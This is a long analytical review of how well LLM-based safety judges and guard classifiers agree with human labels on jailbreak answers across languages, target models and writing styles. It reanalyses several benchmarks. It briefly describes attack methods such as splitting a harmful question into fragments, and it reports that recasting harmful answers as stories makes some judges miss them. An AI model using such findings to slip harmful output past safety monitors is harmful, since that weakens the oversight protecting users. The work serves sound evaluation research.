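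The out-of-distribution test set has 6,300 answers, 630 in each of ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Javanese. None of these answers is in the training data. The set leaves out optimised attacks and adds no new attack methods, so a judge's score on it is no evidence about unfamiliar jailbreaks. A judge that does badly on it has trouble with languages or with a different mix of answers. Even the languages may not be entirely new, because the paper lists multilingual prompts among the sources of the training data.

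The base rate also changes, with humans labelling 33.6% of the in-distribution answers harmful but only 11.4% of the multilingual ones. (One sentence in the paper's appendix mistakenly gives the first figure as 66.4%, but the bar chart and the judges' scores both fit 33.6%.) Liu and colleagues report accuracy, precision, recall and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision and F1 depend on the base rate, but the published scores allow a fairer comparison of the two sets. They fit 1,512 harmful answers in the first set and 720 in the second, and with these counts we can work out how many of each judge's verdicts were right and wrong. In the table below, "predicted" kappa is what the judge would get on the multilingual set if only the base rate had changed.

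| Judge | Sensitivity, first set → multilingual | Specificity, first set → multilingual | Kappa, first set | Kappa, multilingual (predicted) | Kappa, multilingual (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAILJUDGE MultiAgent (GPT-4) | 87% → 71% | 98% → 95% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| JAILJUDGE Guard | 87% → 49% | 94% → 91% | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4, reasons then scores | 74% → 70% | 95% → 90% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
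| Llama-Guard-3 | 81% → 63% | 84% → 88% | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Llama-Guard-2 | 66% → 54% | 89% → 93% | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Beaver-dam-7B | 55% → 15% | 93% → 98% | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

JAILJUDGE MultiAgent is a panel of GPT-4 instances that grade an answer, vote on the grades and then give a final verdict. JAILJUDGE Guard is a version of Llama 2 7B that Liu and colleagues trained on the panel's output. Beaver-dam is an older moderation model built on Llama. ShieldGemma-9B, a classifier from Google, is left out because its published scores on the multilingual set are inconsistent.

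The lower base rate explains most or all of the fall in kappa for the two Llama Guards. Llama-Guard-2's kappa exactly matches the prediction, although it misses more harmful answers and raises fewer false alarms than before. The other four judges do much worse than predicted. JAILJUDGE Guard falls furthest short, missing half of the harmful answers, up from one in eight.

This is some of the clearest evidence so far that in-distribution agreement can mislead people about which judge to use. JAILJUDGE Guard's kappa is 0.18 higher than Llama-Guard-3's on the set that resembles its training data, but lower than that of both Llama Guards on the multilingual set. Its F1 on the multilingual set is 0.45, against 0.52 for Llama-Guard-2 and 0.49 for Llama-Guard-3, although Liu and colleagues write that their methods beat all open baselines on both of their out-of-distribution tests. They attribute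 the weaker result to limited multilingual training, which seems right. If so, more training data in those languages might improve its results there.

Some judges made the opposite error and flagged too many harmless answers. A widely used GPT-4 grading prompt, which scores answers from 1 to 5 against OpenAI's usage policies, still caught 95% of the harmful answers in the multilingual set. But it wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless ones, up from about a quarter, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 62%. Because so few answers in the set are harmful, these false flags would raise the measured ASR to 48%, when the true figure is 11%.

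Liu and colleagues also ran the judges on WildTest, WildGuard's set of more than 1,700 answers, about 16% of them harmful. JAILJUDGE Guard did much better here, with a sensitivity of 76%, a specificity of 94% and a kappa of about 0.68, where the base rate alone would predict 0.76. The GPT-4 panel identified only 59% of the harmful answers, an even smaller share than on the multilingual set. A shortage of training data can't explain this, since the panel wasn't trained on any of these answers. The WildTest annotators may have had a broader idea of harm.

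The labels may favour the GPT-4 panel and JAILJUDGE Guard, which learned from that panel. After the first round of human labelling, Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4 on every answer, and several people relabelled the answers where GPT-4 and the annotator disagreed. Nobody reviewed the mistakes that GPT-4 and the annotator shared, which probably raises both judges' scores. Both test sets were labelled this way, so this doesn't explain why the two judges did worse on the multilingual one, and it may hide part of the drop.

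The base rate also complicates the paper's claim that judges are more biased in low-resource languages, which have little text to train on. The evidence for bias is the panel's F1 score in each language, but the share of harmful answers ranges from 2.5% in Javanese to 18.3% in Vietnamese. If the panel had the same 71% sensitivity and 95% specificity in every language, its F1 would still be about 0.39 at a base rate of 2.5% and about 0.74 at 18.3%. The bias may be real, but differences in base rate alone could produce an F1 gap of that size.

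### HAJailBench

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents HAJailBench, which is larger and covers newer attacks and models. It has 11,100 human-labelled answers to JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. The answers come from 11 target models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under 12 attack settings, including the plain request. Three of the attacks (Crescendo, X-Teaming and Actor) work over several turns, which none of the sets used to validate the standard judges covered. Humans labelled 4.9% of answers harmful for plain requests, 6.7% for GCG and 58.8% for Actor.

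This would be a very good dataset for testing transfer, since one could choose a judge on some attacks or models and test it on the others. Lin and colleagues didn't use it that way. They break down the human labels by attack and by target model, but their comparison of judges gives each judge a single kappa over all the answers:

| Judge | Kappa on HAJailBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.76 |
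| Lin and colleagues' debate judge (Qwen3-14B) | 0.73 |
| JAILJUDGE's multi-agent method (Qwen3-14B) | 0.55 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.05 |
| Llama-Guard-3 | −0.01 |

In the debate judge, one copy of a chat model argues that the answer is unsafe, a second defends it, and a third decides. The judge has no special training, so no attack counts as seen or unseen in training. But Lin and colleagues report the design with three rounds of debate, which scored 0.733 on HAJailBench, against 0.714 for two rounds and 0.726 for four. They evaluated the judge on the same answers used for this comparison, so the attacks were not held out from its development. The number of rounds has little effect, at least between two and five.

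Pooling such different attacks can also inflate a judge's kappa. A judge could ignore the content of an answer, recognise which attack produced it, perhaps from its style, and label every answer from the four most successful attacks harmful and all the others harmless. If each attack contributed the same number of answers, this judge's kappa would be about 0.34, close to ShieldGemma-9B's, but within any one attack it would be zero. Real judges are unlikely to work like this, but some of their pooled agreement could come from telling attacks apart, and only separate figures for each attack would show how much.

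The labelling also gives an advantage to GPT-4o, the judge with the highest kappa. Humans reviewed a label again only when the first human score, GPT-4o's score and DeepSeek's score spanned more than two points on a ten-point scale. The reviewers didn't see the models' scores, but first-round mistakes that both models shared went unreviewed.

Llama-Guard-3's result on HAJailBench is hard to believe. By the calculation above, the same model had a kappa of 0.64 on JAILJUDGE's first test set and 0.41 on the multilingual one. The base rate can't be the cause, because the average ASR across HAJailBench's attacks is about 29%, close to the 33.6% in JAILJUDGE's first set. Either the classifier fails completely on these answers or Lin and colleagues ran it incorrectly, and they offer no explanation. On *SoK*'s own human-labelled sample, Llama Guard had a kappa of 0.80, close to the 0.84 between humans,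 and its ASR was 8.3 percentage points from the human one. The versions may differ, but kappa ranges from 0 to 0.80 within this one family of classifiers, so any single figure is a poor guide to how it will do on new answers.

The paper's only transfer test is a rerun on JAILJUDGE's in-distribution set, with Qwen3-14B as the model behind both multi-agent methods. The debate judge's kappa fell from 0.73 to 0.68, while that of JAILJUDGE's method rose from 0.55 to 0.60. The debate judge kept the higher kappa, but its lead shrank by more than half, from 0.18 to 0.08. Five of the seven attack methods in JAILJUDGE (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz) are also in HAJailBench, so the main changes are in the requests, the target models and the annotators. Lin and colleagues take the result as evidence that their judge transfers, and it does support that for these familiar attacks.

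## The same judge on different target models

None of these collections reports a judge's agreement with people separately for each target model, although HAJailBench has the labels needed to calculate it. Three other studies report it, and their judges seem much better on some models than on others. Most of that variation comes from how many harmful answers each model gave, but in a few cases the judge seems to have actually judged worse.

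### One validation set, ten target models

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind JAILJUDGE, tested nine classifiers on the HarmBench validation set. Most are guard models, which companies use to block harmful chatbot requests and answers, and which researchers also use as judges. The team grouped the answers by target model, dropped the models with very few answers, and calculated each classifier's F1 for each of the ten remaining groups.

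The HarmBench classifier scored 70.6 on answers from Llama 2 and 100 on answers from Qwen. Aegis-Guard-Defensive, a guard model from Nvidia, ranged from 31.2 on Llama 2 to 89.3 on Zephyr. WildGuard had the narrowest range, from 80.0 to 94.5. Eight of the nine classifiers got their lowest score on Llama 2. Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that guard models are not consistently reliable across target models.

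Each group has only 33 to 69 answers, so some of the spread is due to chance. At the HarmBench classifier's overall error rate, F1 on an average group of 54 answers has a standard error of about four points. Ten such scores typically span about three standard errors, so we'd expect a gap of around 13 points between the highest and lowest scores even if the classifier were equally good on every model. WildGuard's whole range is about that size (14.5 points), but the HarmBench classifier's is more than twice as large (29.4 points). Aegis-Guard-Defensive makes more errors, so chance could give it a range of about 20 points, but its actual range is 58.

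The base rate explains most of the rest. The paper gives the number of answers in each group but not how many were harmful. The scores themselves reveal this, because

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors)

where hits are the harmful answers that the classifier flagged, and errors are its misses plus its false alarms. In groups this small, only a few pairs of whole numbers fit a score published to one decimal place. WildGuard's 91.3 on Qwen, for example, is 42/46, or 21 hits and 4 errors, so Qwen gave at least 21 harmful answers. Doing this for every group gives the counts below, which could be off by a few. They add up to 254 harmful answers out of 540, or 47%, close to the 45% in the full validation set.

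| Target model | Answers | Harmful | HarmBench classifier, F1 | HarmBench classifier, errors | Aegis-Guard-Defensive, F1 | Imaginary constant judge, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 69 | 6 (9%) | 70.6 | 5 | 31.2 | 23 |
| Qwen | 62 | 21 (34%) | 100.0 | 0 | 66.7 | 59 |
| Baichuan2 | 64 | 27 (42%) | 89.7 | 6 | 60.3 | 66 |
| Vicuna | 68 | 31 (46%) | 90.9 | 6 | 63.3 | 68 |
| Orca2 | 65 | 30 (46%) | 86.2 | 9 | 65.8 | 69 |
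| Koala | 59 | 32 (54%) | 88.9 | 8 | 69.9 | 74 |
| OpenChat | 38 | 21 (55%) | 89.4 | 5 | 78.3 | 74 |
| Solar | 45 | 29 (64%) | 90.6 | 6 | 71.2 | 79 |
| Zephyr | 33 | 26 (79%) | 94.5 | 3 | 89.3 | 85 |
| Starling | 37 | 31 (84%) | 90.9 | 6 | 84.4 | 87 |

The last column gives the F1 scores of a hypothetical judge that catches 85% of harmful answers and passes 46% of harmless ones on every target model, which are roughly Aegis-Guard-Defensive's overall rates. These scores range from 23 to 87, a wider range than the real one, and each is within nine points of the real score. So the 58-point spread in the real scores, the largest in the paper, is about what we'd expect from a judge that has the same error rates on every target model.

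The HarmBench classifier's result on Llama 2 is even more misleading. Its F1 is lowest on this model, but it made only about five errors in 69 answers, its second-lowest error rate. Few of those answers were harmful, so five errors lowered F1 a lot. With the sensitivity and specificity that Gao measured on the whole set, its F1 on Llama 2 would have been about 53.

Qwen is the exception, and its answers may well be easier to judge. A classifier that errs on 10% of answers would get 62 in a row right only about once in 700 tries, and seven of the nine classifiers also have their lowest calibration error (explained below) on Qwen's answers. Across the other target models, the HarmBench classifier's error rate ranges from 7% to 16%, which is no more variation than chance would produce.

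Liu, Huang and colleagues have a different explanation, which is the variety of the training data. The Aegis guards learned from the answers of a single model, Mistral, and the Llama Guards from Meta's internal models, while WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers learned from many models. The evidence for this is mixed:

- WildGuard does have the narrowest range. But Llama-Guard-2, with a range of 18.9 points, varies less than either HarmBench classifier, and the main HarmBench classifier varies about as much as the first Llama Guard.
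- If a guard model does best on answers like those it trained on, the Llama Guards should do well on Llama 2. The first and third versions get their lowest F1 there.
- The Aegis guards do get their three best scores on Zephyr, Starling and OpenChat, which are all built on Mistral 7B. But those groups have many harmful answers, and the imaginary judge, which has no training data, also does well on them.

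The classifiers with varied training data make fewer mistakes overall. The HarmBench classifier was wrong on about 10% of the answers, and Aegis-Guard-Defensive on more than a third. But Mazeika and colleagues used this same set to develop the HarmBench classifiers, which gave those two an advantage.

### Calibration error

The main subject of the paper is calibration, or whether a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. If a judge is 90% sure of each of 100 labels, about 90 of them should be correct. Liu, Huang and colleagues measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the labels into 15 equal bands of confidence and compute

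ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of labels in band b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the share of correct labels and the average confidence in that band. Suppose a judge gives 60 labels with 95% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and gives 40 labels with 70% confidence and gets 28 right (70%). The first band is off by 15 points and the second by none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15, or 9%.

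Across the ten target models, the HarmBench classifier's ECE ranges from 6.4% (Qwen) to 26.7% (Koala), WildGuard's from 9.2% (Qwen) to 37.3% (Koala), and the first Llama Guard's from 10.5% (Llama 2) to 49.4% (Solar). More varied training data doesn't narrow this range. Both Aegis guards have a narrower range than WildGuard or either HarmBench classifier, although their average ECE is higher.

These figures also depend on sample size, because when 33 answers fall into 15 bands, many bands hold only two or three labels, and accuracy there can easily differ from confidence by chance. Calibration errors in opposite directions on different models also cancel when the groups are pooled. WildGuard's ECE is 13.1% on the whole set but averages 19.8% over the ten groups, and Aegis-Guard-Permissive's, a more lenient version of the Nvidia guard, rises from 12.1% to 27.6%.

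The HarmBench classifier's published ECE is higher on the whole set (27.1%) than on average over the groups (20.1%). Pooling the groups can cancel errors but not add to them, so the 62 answers left out of the groups would need an ECE above 90% to explain the difference. One of the two figures is therefore probably wrong.

A poorly calibrated judge can still give correct labels, and attack success rates depend only on the labels. Calibration matters more to researchers who move the cut-off, average the scores, or send only uncertain answers to human readers. A rule such as "check everything below 90% confidence" would catch most of a judge's mistakes on one target model and few of them on another. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a judge's confidences by a single factor without changing any label, barely helped. It lowered the average ECE across the ten models by less than three points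 for every classifier except MD-Judge, for which it raised the average slightly.

The calibration error does point to bad labels in one case, the HarmBench classifier on WildGuard's own test set, where the ECE is 52.5%. The classifier is very confident in most of its labels, so an error that large means it probably got only about half of them right. More than half of the requests in that set are harmless, and Chao and colleagues had already found that the classifier raises many false alarms on such requests. Such false alarms would explain the failure without any change in how the target models write.

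### Llama Guard 3 on five models under one attack

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) present a multi-turn attack in *Jigsaw Puzzles*. The attack cuts a harmful question into harmless fragments, sends them one at a time, and then tells the model to put them together and answer, starting with a disclaimer that the answer is hypothetical. They ran the attack on five target models with 189 questions and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

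To check Llama Guard 3, they drew 500 answers at random. One author and a GPT-4 judge each scored every answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as harmful only if both scores were at least 3. The reference label is therefore stricter than a human label. If Llama Guard 3 and the author both found an answer harmful but GPT-4 didn't, Llama Guard 3's verdict counted as a false alarm. GPT-4 was also one of the target models, so it graded some of its own answers.

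Llama Guard 3's kappa was 0.747 overall, but it ranged from 0.830 on GPT-4o to 0.551 on GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rate (ASR) also varied, which changes kappa even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The last column below shows what kappa would be on each model if the judge had 97% sensitivity and 82% specificity on all of them, with the base rate that would give the published ASR.

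| Target model | ASR per attempt | Kappa, reported | Kappa, constant judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The low kappa on GPT-4 is almost exactly what the base rate predicts. Only the kappa on GPT-4o-mini clearly differs from the prediction. Yang and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model that sometimes fails to reassemble the question and answers only part of it, so Llama Guard 3 flags answers that don't help with the original request. This is a plausible case of model shift, since a less capable target gives a kind of harmless answer that the judge handles badly.

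An experiment by Liu, Huang and colleagues makes this more believable. They gave the three Llama Guards requests with a blank space in place of the answer. A blank can't be harmful, but the average probability that the guards gave to "safe" was only 16% to 29% when the request was unsafe, compared with about 63% when it was safe. A judge that relies this heavily on the request will tend to flag a confused or irrelevant answer to a harmful question. Some target models also give deliberately false instructions, which are even harder to label.

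The evidence from Jigsaw Puzzles is weak, though. If the 500 answers were spread evenly, each model had about 100, and about five answers account for the gap between kappas of 0.78 and 0.55. The sample may also include answers from weaker versions of the attack, in which case the base rates would differ from those in the table.

### MultiBreak's human evaluation

*MultiBreak* has the largest differences between target models. Song, Liu and colleagues, who built this benchmark, compared Llama Guard and a GPT judge with human labels on answers from five models. They don't describe the sample or the annotators, but all the published rates fit 149 answers per model. This makes it possible to work out what each judge got right:

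| Target model | Harmful, by human label | Llama Guard: harmful answers caught | Llama Guard: false alarms | Llama Guard: kappa | GPT judge: harmful answers caught | GPT judge: false alarms | GPT judge: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 134 | 109 | 9 of 15 | 0.15 | 5 | 0 of 15 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 140 | 114 | 5 of 9 | 0.12 | 13 | 1 of 9 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 138 | 107 | 0 of 11 | 0.34 | 127 | 2 of 11 | 0.54 |
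| Llama 3.1 8B | 108 | 98 | 1 of 41 | 0.83 | 28 | 1 of 41 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 104 | 79 | 8 of 45 | 0.53 | 93 | 6 of 45 | 0.74 |

Llama Guard agreed with the human labels on 93% of the Llama 3.1 answers and on 77% to 79% of the answers from each of the other four models. Its sensitivity was fairly steady, from 76% to 91%, so its very low kappas on DeepSeek and Qwen3 are due in large part to the base rate of harmful answers, which was above 90% on Qwen3. With Llama Guard's pooled sensitivity and specificity (both 81%), kappa would be about 0.37 on DeepSeek and 0.27 on Qwen3.

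The actual kappas are even lower because of false alarms. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 14 of the 24 harmless answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3, compared with 9 of the 97 from the other three models. Twenty-four answers is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to produce a difference this large.

A likely reason is that these models refuse in different ways. Song and colleagues describe Llama 3.1's refusals as short and direct, such as a single sentence that ends the conversation, and Gemini's as structured explanations. DeepSeek sometimes mixes disclaimers with harmful strategies, and Qwen3 rarely refuses outright and often carries on after a warning. So Llama 3.1's harmless answers are mostly plain refusals, which any judge can recognise, while those from DeepSeek and Qwen3 probably include many that come close to being harmful. Llama Guard is itself a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1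 8B and gets by far its best result on that model, but the easy refusals alone could explain this.

The GPT judge failed differently. It caught 92% of the harmful answers from GPT-4.1-mini and 89% of those from Gemini, but only 26% from Llama 3.1, 9% from Qwen3 and 4% from DeepSeek. A change in the base rate can't explain this drop in sensitivity. Taken at face value, this is the clearest loss of judging ability in any of these studies.

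There are good reasons to doubt it. The GPT judge flagged 3% of DeepSeek's answers, 9% of Qwen3's and 19% of Llama 3.1's in the human-labelled sample, but it reported single-attempt success rates of 27%, 48% and 63% for the same three models in the main experiment. Llama Guard's figures are close in the two experiments (79%, 80% and 66% in the sample, and 83%, 81% and 68% in the main run), so the sample seems representative, and something about the GPT judge must have been different. The paper calls it GPT-4.1-mini in the caption of the human evaluation and GPT-4o-mini elsewhere.

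The low kappas are also on the three open models and the high ones on the two models behind a commercial interface, so there might have been a fault in how the open models' answers reached the judge. Whatever the cause, the low kappas probably don't apply to the judge that produced the benchmark's success rates.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Two of its authors labelled 200 answers from three models without seeing the model names or any judge's verdicts. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 93%, catching 99 of the 112 unsafe answers and wrongly flagging one of the 88 safe ones. These were answers to plain harmful requests from three benchmarks, so answers to a multi-turn attack could still be harder to judge, but a drop in sensitivity from 88% to 4% would be extraordinary.

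Song and colleagues also ran two newer judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, on the benchmark without human labels:

| Target model | Harmful, by human label in the sample | ASR by Qwen3Guard | ASR by gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 75% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93% | 68% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 90% | 74% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 59% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 55% | 59% |

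Qwen3Guard's and gpt-oss-safeguard's jailbreak rates differ by about 30 points on DeepSeek and Qwen3 and by no more than 10 on the other three models. The two judges also rank the models in almost opposite orders. Qwen3-8B is the easiest of the five to jailbreak according to Qwen3Guard and the hardest according to gpt-oss-safeguard. Qwen3Guard's order is close to the human one, although its rates are 13 to 25 points lower than the human rates. A researcher who used only gpt-oss-safeguard would get the safety ranking of these models badly wrong.

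In both of these multi-turn studies, every target model faced the same attack, so the attack can't explain differences between models within a study. But a model that resists the attack gives fewer harmful answers and also writes different harmless ones, so the base rate of harmful answers and the style of the answers change together. In the HarmBench set, the attacks vary as well. When Llama Guard's results are compared across the studies, the attack, the models, the annotators and the definition of harm all differ. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also measures the effect of a new target model, using its own human labels.

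### Reasoning models and frontier models

Reasoning models write out a reasoning trace before they answer, and the trace can contain harmful detail even when the final answer refuses. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), the kappa between a pair of chat-model judges and three human annotators on 80 samples was 0.708 for reasoning traces and 0.741 for final answers. With so few samples, a gap of 0.03 is too small to show that traces are harder to judge. The judges' scores also correlated with the human scores slightly better than the humans' scores did with each other.

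*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports even better agreement for a GPT-4 judge, with a kappa of 0.92 on 100 answers. People labelled 49 answers harmful and 51 harmless, which is the most favourable mix for kappa. The three annotators also agreed almost perfectly (0.97), so the answers were probably clear-cut. With four errors in 100 answers, the judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 90% to 98%. The kappa pools all the target models, so the judge could do badly on one of them without lowering it much.

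*Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports human results for each model. Five annotators judged the answers that one attack drew from o1-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and an answer counted as a jailbreak when at least three of them agreed. By this measure, the attack's success rates were 88%, 48% and 94%. The paper's automated judge puts the models in the same order, but this doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that its results don't depend on the judge. With three models, a judge could be off by 20 points on all of them, or wrong about many individual answers, and still give the same order.

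Most of the evidence for the strongest closed models shows judges disagreeing with each other. Song and colleagues compared their two original judges on four older multi-turn benchmarks, with GPT-5 as the target. Success rates were between 0.6% and 8.7% according to Llama Guard, and between 42% and 52% according to GPT-4o-mini. At least one judge must be wrong, but we can't tell how far off each one is without human labels.

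*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five judges, each from a different company, on 6,840 attempted jailbreaks of the two models. GPT-6 Astra Pro, Qwen3.8 Max, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro labeled between 58% and 67% of the answers harmful, and any two of them agreed on 81% to 89% of the attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled only 20% harmful. The study counts an attempt as a jailbreak only when at least four of the five judges label the answer harmful. Because Gemini flags so few answers, the other four must usually all agree.

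This rule should cut false alarms, but it doesn't show that the panel is right. Four judges that define harm similarly can make the same mistakes, and Gemini may be too lenient or the only one applying a strict definition. The panel also reviewed only candidate successes, so it never saw harmful answers missed at the first stage.

False alarms matter most on models that resist most attacks. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows how common they can be, although it varies the prompts instead of the target model. Its automated judges flagged 352 answers to harmless prompts as harmful, about 7.8 times as many as humans did. They missed 42% of the truly harmful answers, so only about 26 of the 352 flags were correct.

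*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) provides the most direct recent test of whether one correction works for several models. It compares one judge with human labels on 1,148 coherent answers from four models. The judge labelled 212 refusals as compliance and 10 compliant answers as refusals, so the models' average vulnerability was 0.477 by its labels and 0.301 by the human labels. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity of about 74%.

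The study then tests whether the judge's errors depend on each model's training data. It finds no significant dependence (p = 0.32), so it applies the same correction to every model. But the precision estimates for each kind of training data rest on so few answers that their intervals cover most of the range from 0 to 1. The test could easily have missed a large difference between the models, in which case the shared correction would overcorrect some models and undercorrect others.

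## Restyled and translated answers

A new target model usually changes both the share of answers that are harmful and the style of the answers. Eiras and colleagues changed only the style, so theirs is the cleanest test of format shift so far.

### The same 100 answers in three styles

Eiras and colleagues randomly drew 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from the JailbreakBench examples, where most of the jailbreak answers came from Vicuna. They had Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, rewrite each answer as a bullet-point list, in a formal news tone, and as a story. They told the model to change only the style and keep the same keywords and information. Human relabelling, done without access to the original labels, matched them on 100% of the bullet-point answers and stories and 99% of the news answers.

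Every version has the same base rate, requests, target models and definition of harm, so if a judge's error rates change, the writing style is the likely cause.

The paper reports error rates, which convert easily into counts because there are 50 answers of each kind. Each cell below gives the number of harmful answers the judge missed, then the number of harmless answers it flagged.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
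|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 / 11 | 7 / 8 | 12 / 10 | 18 / 7 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 25 / 5 | 24 / 5 | 26 / 4 | 35 / 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 / 6 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 6 / 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 / 6 | 1 / 6 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 9 |

Bullet points made almost no difference, and every judge's accuracy rose by a point or two. Stories did the damage. The HarmBench classifier missed three times as many harmful answers as before, and ShieldGemma missed ten more than the 25 it was already missing. (The paper's text says WildGuard's miss rate rose by 12 points, but its table shows a rise of 10, from 2% to 12%.)

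The next table adds the ASR that each judge would report on these 100 answers and 95% intervals for the share of harmful answers missed.

| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, story | ASR, original → story (humans: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% (6–24%) | 36% (24–50%) | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 50% (37–63%) | 70% (56–81%) | 30% → 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% (0–10%) | 12% (6–24%) | 55% → 47% |
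| Llama Guard 3 | 4% (1–13%) | 2% (0–10%) | 54% → 58% |

The HarmBench classifier would make a model that answered in stories look 16 points safer than one that gave the same information plainly. Its accuracy fell by only eight points, from 83% to 75%, because it also raised fewer false alarms. WildGuard and ShieldGemma also missed more harmful answers and raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that the stories made the judges more lenient, as a higher cut-off for calling an answer harmful would, and may also have made them worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones.

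### Which differences the sample can support

The intervals are wide, but they slightly understate the evidence because each judge graded the same 50 harmful answers in both versions. The comparison therefore depends on how many verdicts flipped in each direction. The paper doesn't report those numbers, but its totals limit what they could be.

The HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses could all be answers that flipped to "harmless", with none flipping back. If flips in either direction were equally likely, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 tries. At the other extreme, the classifier could have caught all six answers it originally missed and missed 18 new ones, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The rise in misses is probably real in both cases, but its size is uncertain. In the second case, the interval for the rise runs from about 6 to 42 percentage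 points.

ShieldGemma's rise from 25 to 35 is less certain. It is significant at the usual 5% level only if no more than five answers flipped the other way. The HarmBench classifier's rise from 6 to 12 on news answers is significant only if none did. WildGuard's five extra misses and Llama Guard 3's three extra false alarms are not significant, however many answers flipped the other way.

The experiment makes 24 comparisons (four judges, three styles and two kinds of error), so about one can be expected to pass a 5% test by luck. The sample supports one firm conclusion, that the HarmBench classifier misses more harmful answers when they are written as stories. ShieldGemma probably does too.

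The Llama Guards rely heavily on the request, as their verdicts on blank answers showed, so a change in the answer's style would affect them less. Llama Guard 3's steadiness may therefore not mean that its verdicts depend closely on the content of the answers.

The human relabelling matched all 100 original labels, which seems almost too good to me. The three experts who labelled the original examples agreed with each other about 95% of the time, and a new reader with that rate of agreement would match all 100 labels less than 1% of the time. Clear-cut examples would raise the odds, but the paper refers to "the human annotator" in the singular, so one person may have done all the relabelling. The printed example turns a numbered list of ways to infiltrate a government agency into atmospheric prose about shadowy figures. A stricter reader could reasonably judge the story less useful to a criminal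 than the list, in which case some of the new "misses" would be correct verdicts.

The experiment also covers only one rewriting model and one story instruction, though many role-play attacks ask for stories. Eiras and colleagues also altered answers to mislead the judges, and one judge classified every harmful answer as safe.

These results matter for benchmarks that use several judges and have people review only the difficult cases. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) disguises harmful requests in literary and other styles, has three chat models vote on each answer, and sends an answer to human reviewers if there is no majority or it is flagged as uncertain. Three judges choosing between two labels always produce a majority unless one fails to answer. If a style makes two of them too lenient, human reviewers may never see the mistake.

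### Answers in other languages

A change of language is harder to isolate than a change of style, because target models write worse in some languages than in others. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tested small open models with 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages. GPT-4o labelled every answer safe, unsafe or invalid. An answer was invalid if it was not in natural sentences, was irrelevant, or showed that the model did not understand the request.

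To compare judges, Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the answers of one model, Llama 3 8B, as well. Four of the ten languages show the pattern, with the counts in the order safe / unsafe / invalid:

| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 305 / 9 / 0 | 307 / 8 / 0 |
| Vietnamese | 263 / 33 / 19 | 271 / 41 / 3 |
| Swahili | 88 / 129 / 94 | 111 / 133 / 71 |
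| Javanese | 163 / 33 / 139 | 178 / 46 / 111 |

(The Javanese rows add up to 335 answers, 20 more than there were requests, so at least one count in each is wrong.)

GPT-4o and Claude both labeled many answers invalid in Swahili and Javanese and none in English, so most of the answers they labeled invalid are probably garbled. But GPT-4o labeled more answers invalid than Claude did in every language except English, 305 in total against 199. Either GPT-4o is stricter about what counts as an answer, or it has more trouble reading some of them.

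The "invalid" label matters because a yes/no judge has to count invalid answers as either successful or failed attacks. In Swahili, GPT-4o's attack success rate is 41% if invalid answers count as failures, 59% if they are excluded, and 72% if a yes/no judge counts them all as successes. In English, all three figures are 3%. So two judges that agree perfectly in English could differ by about 30 points in Swahili just because they treat invalid answers differently.

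Zhang, Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4o against people on 300 answers, ten for each language from each of three models. Their comparison gives only totals:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 164 | 136 |
| GPT-4o | 150 | 150 |

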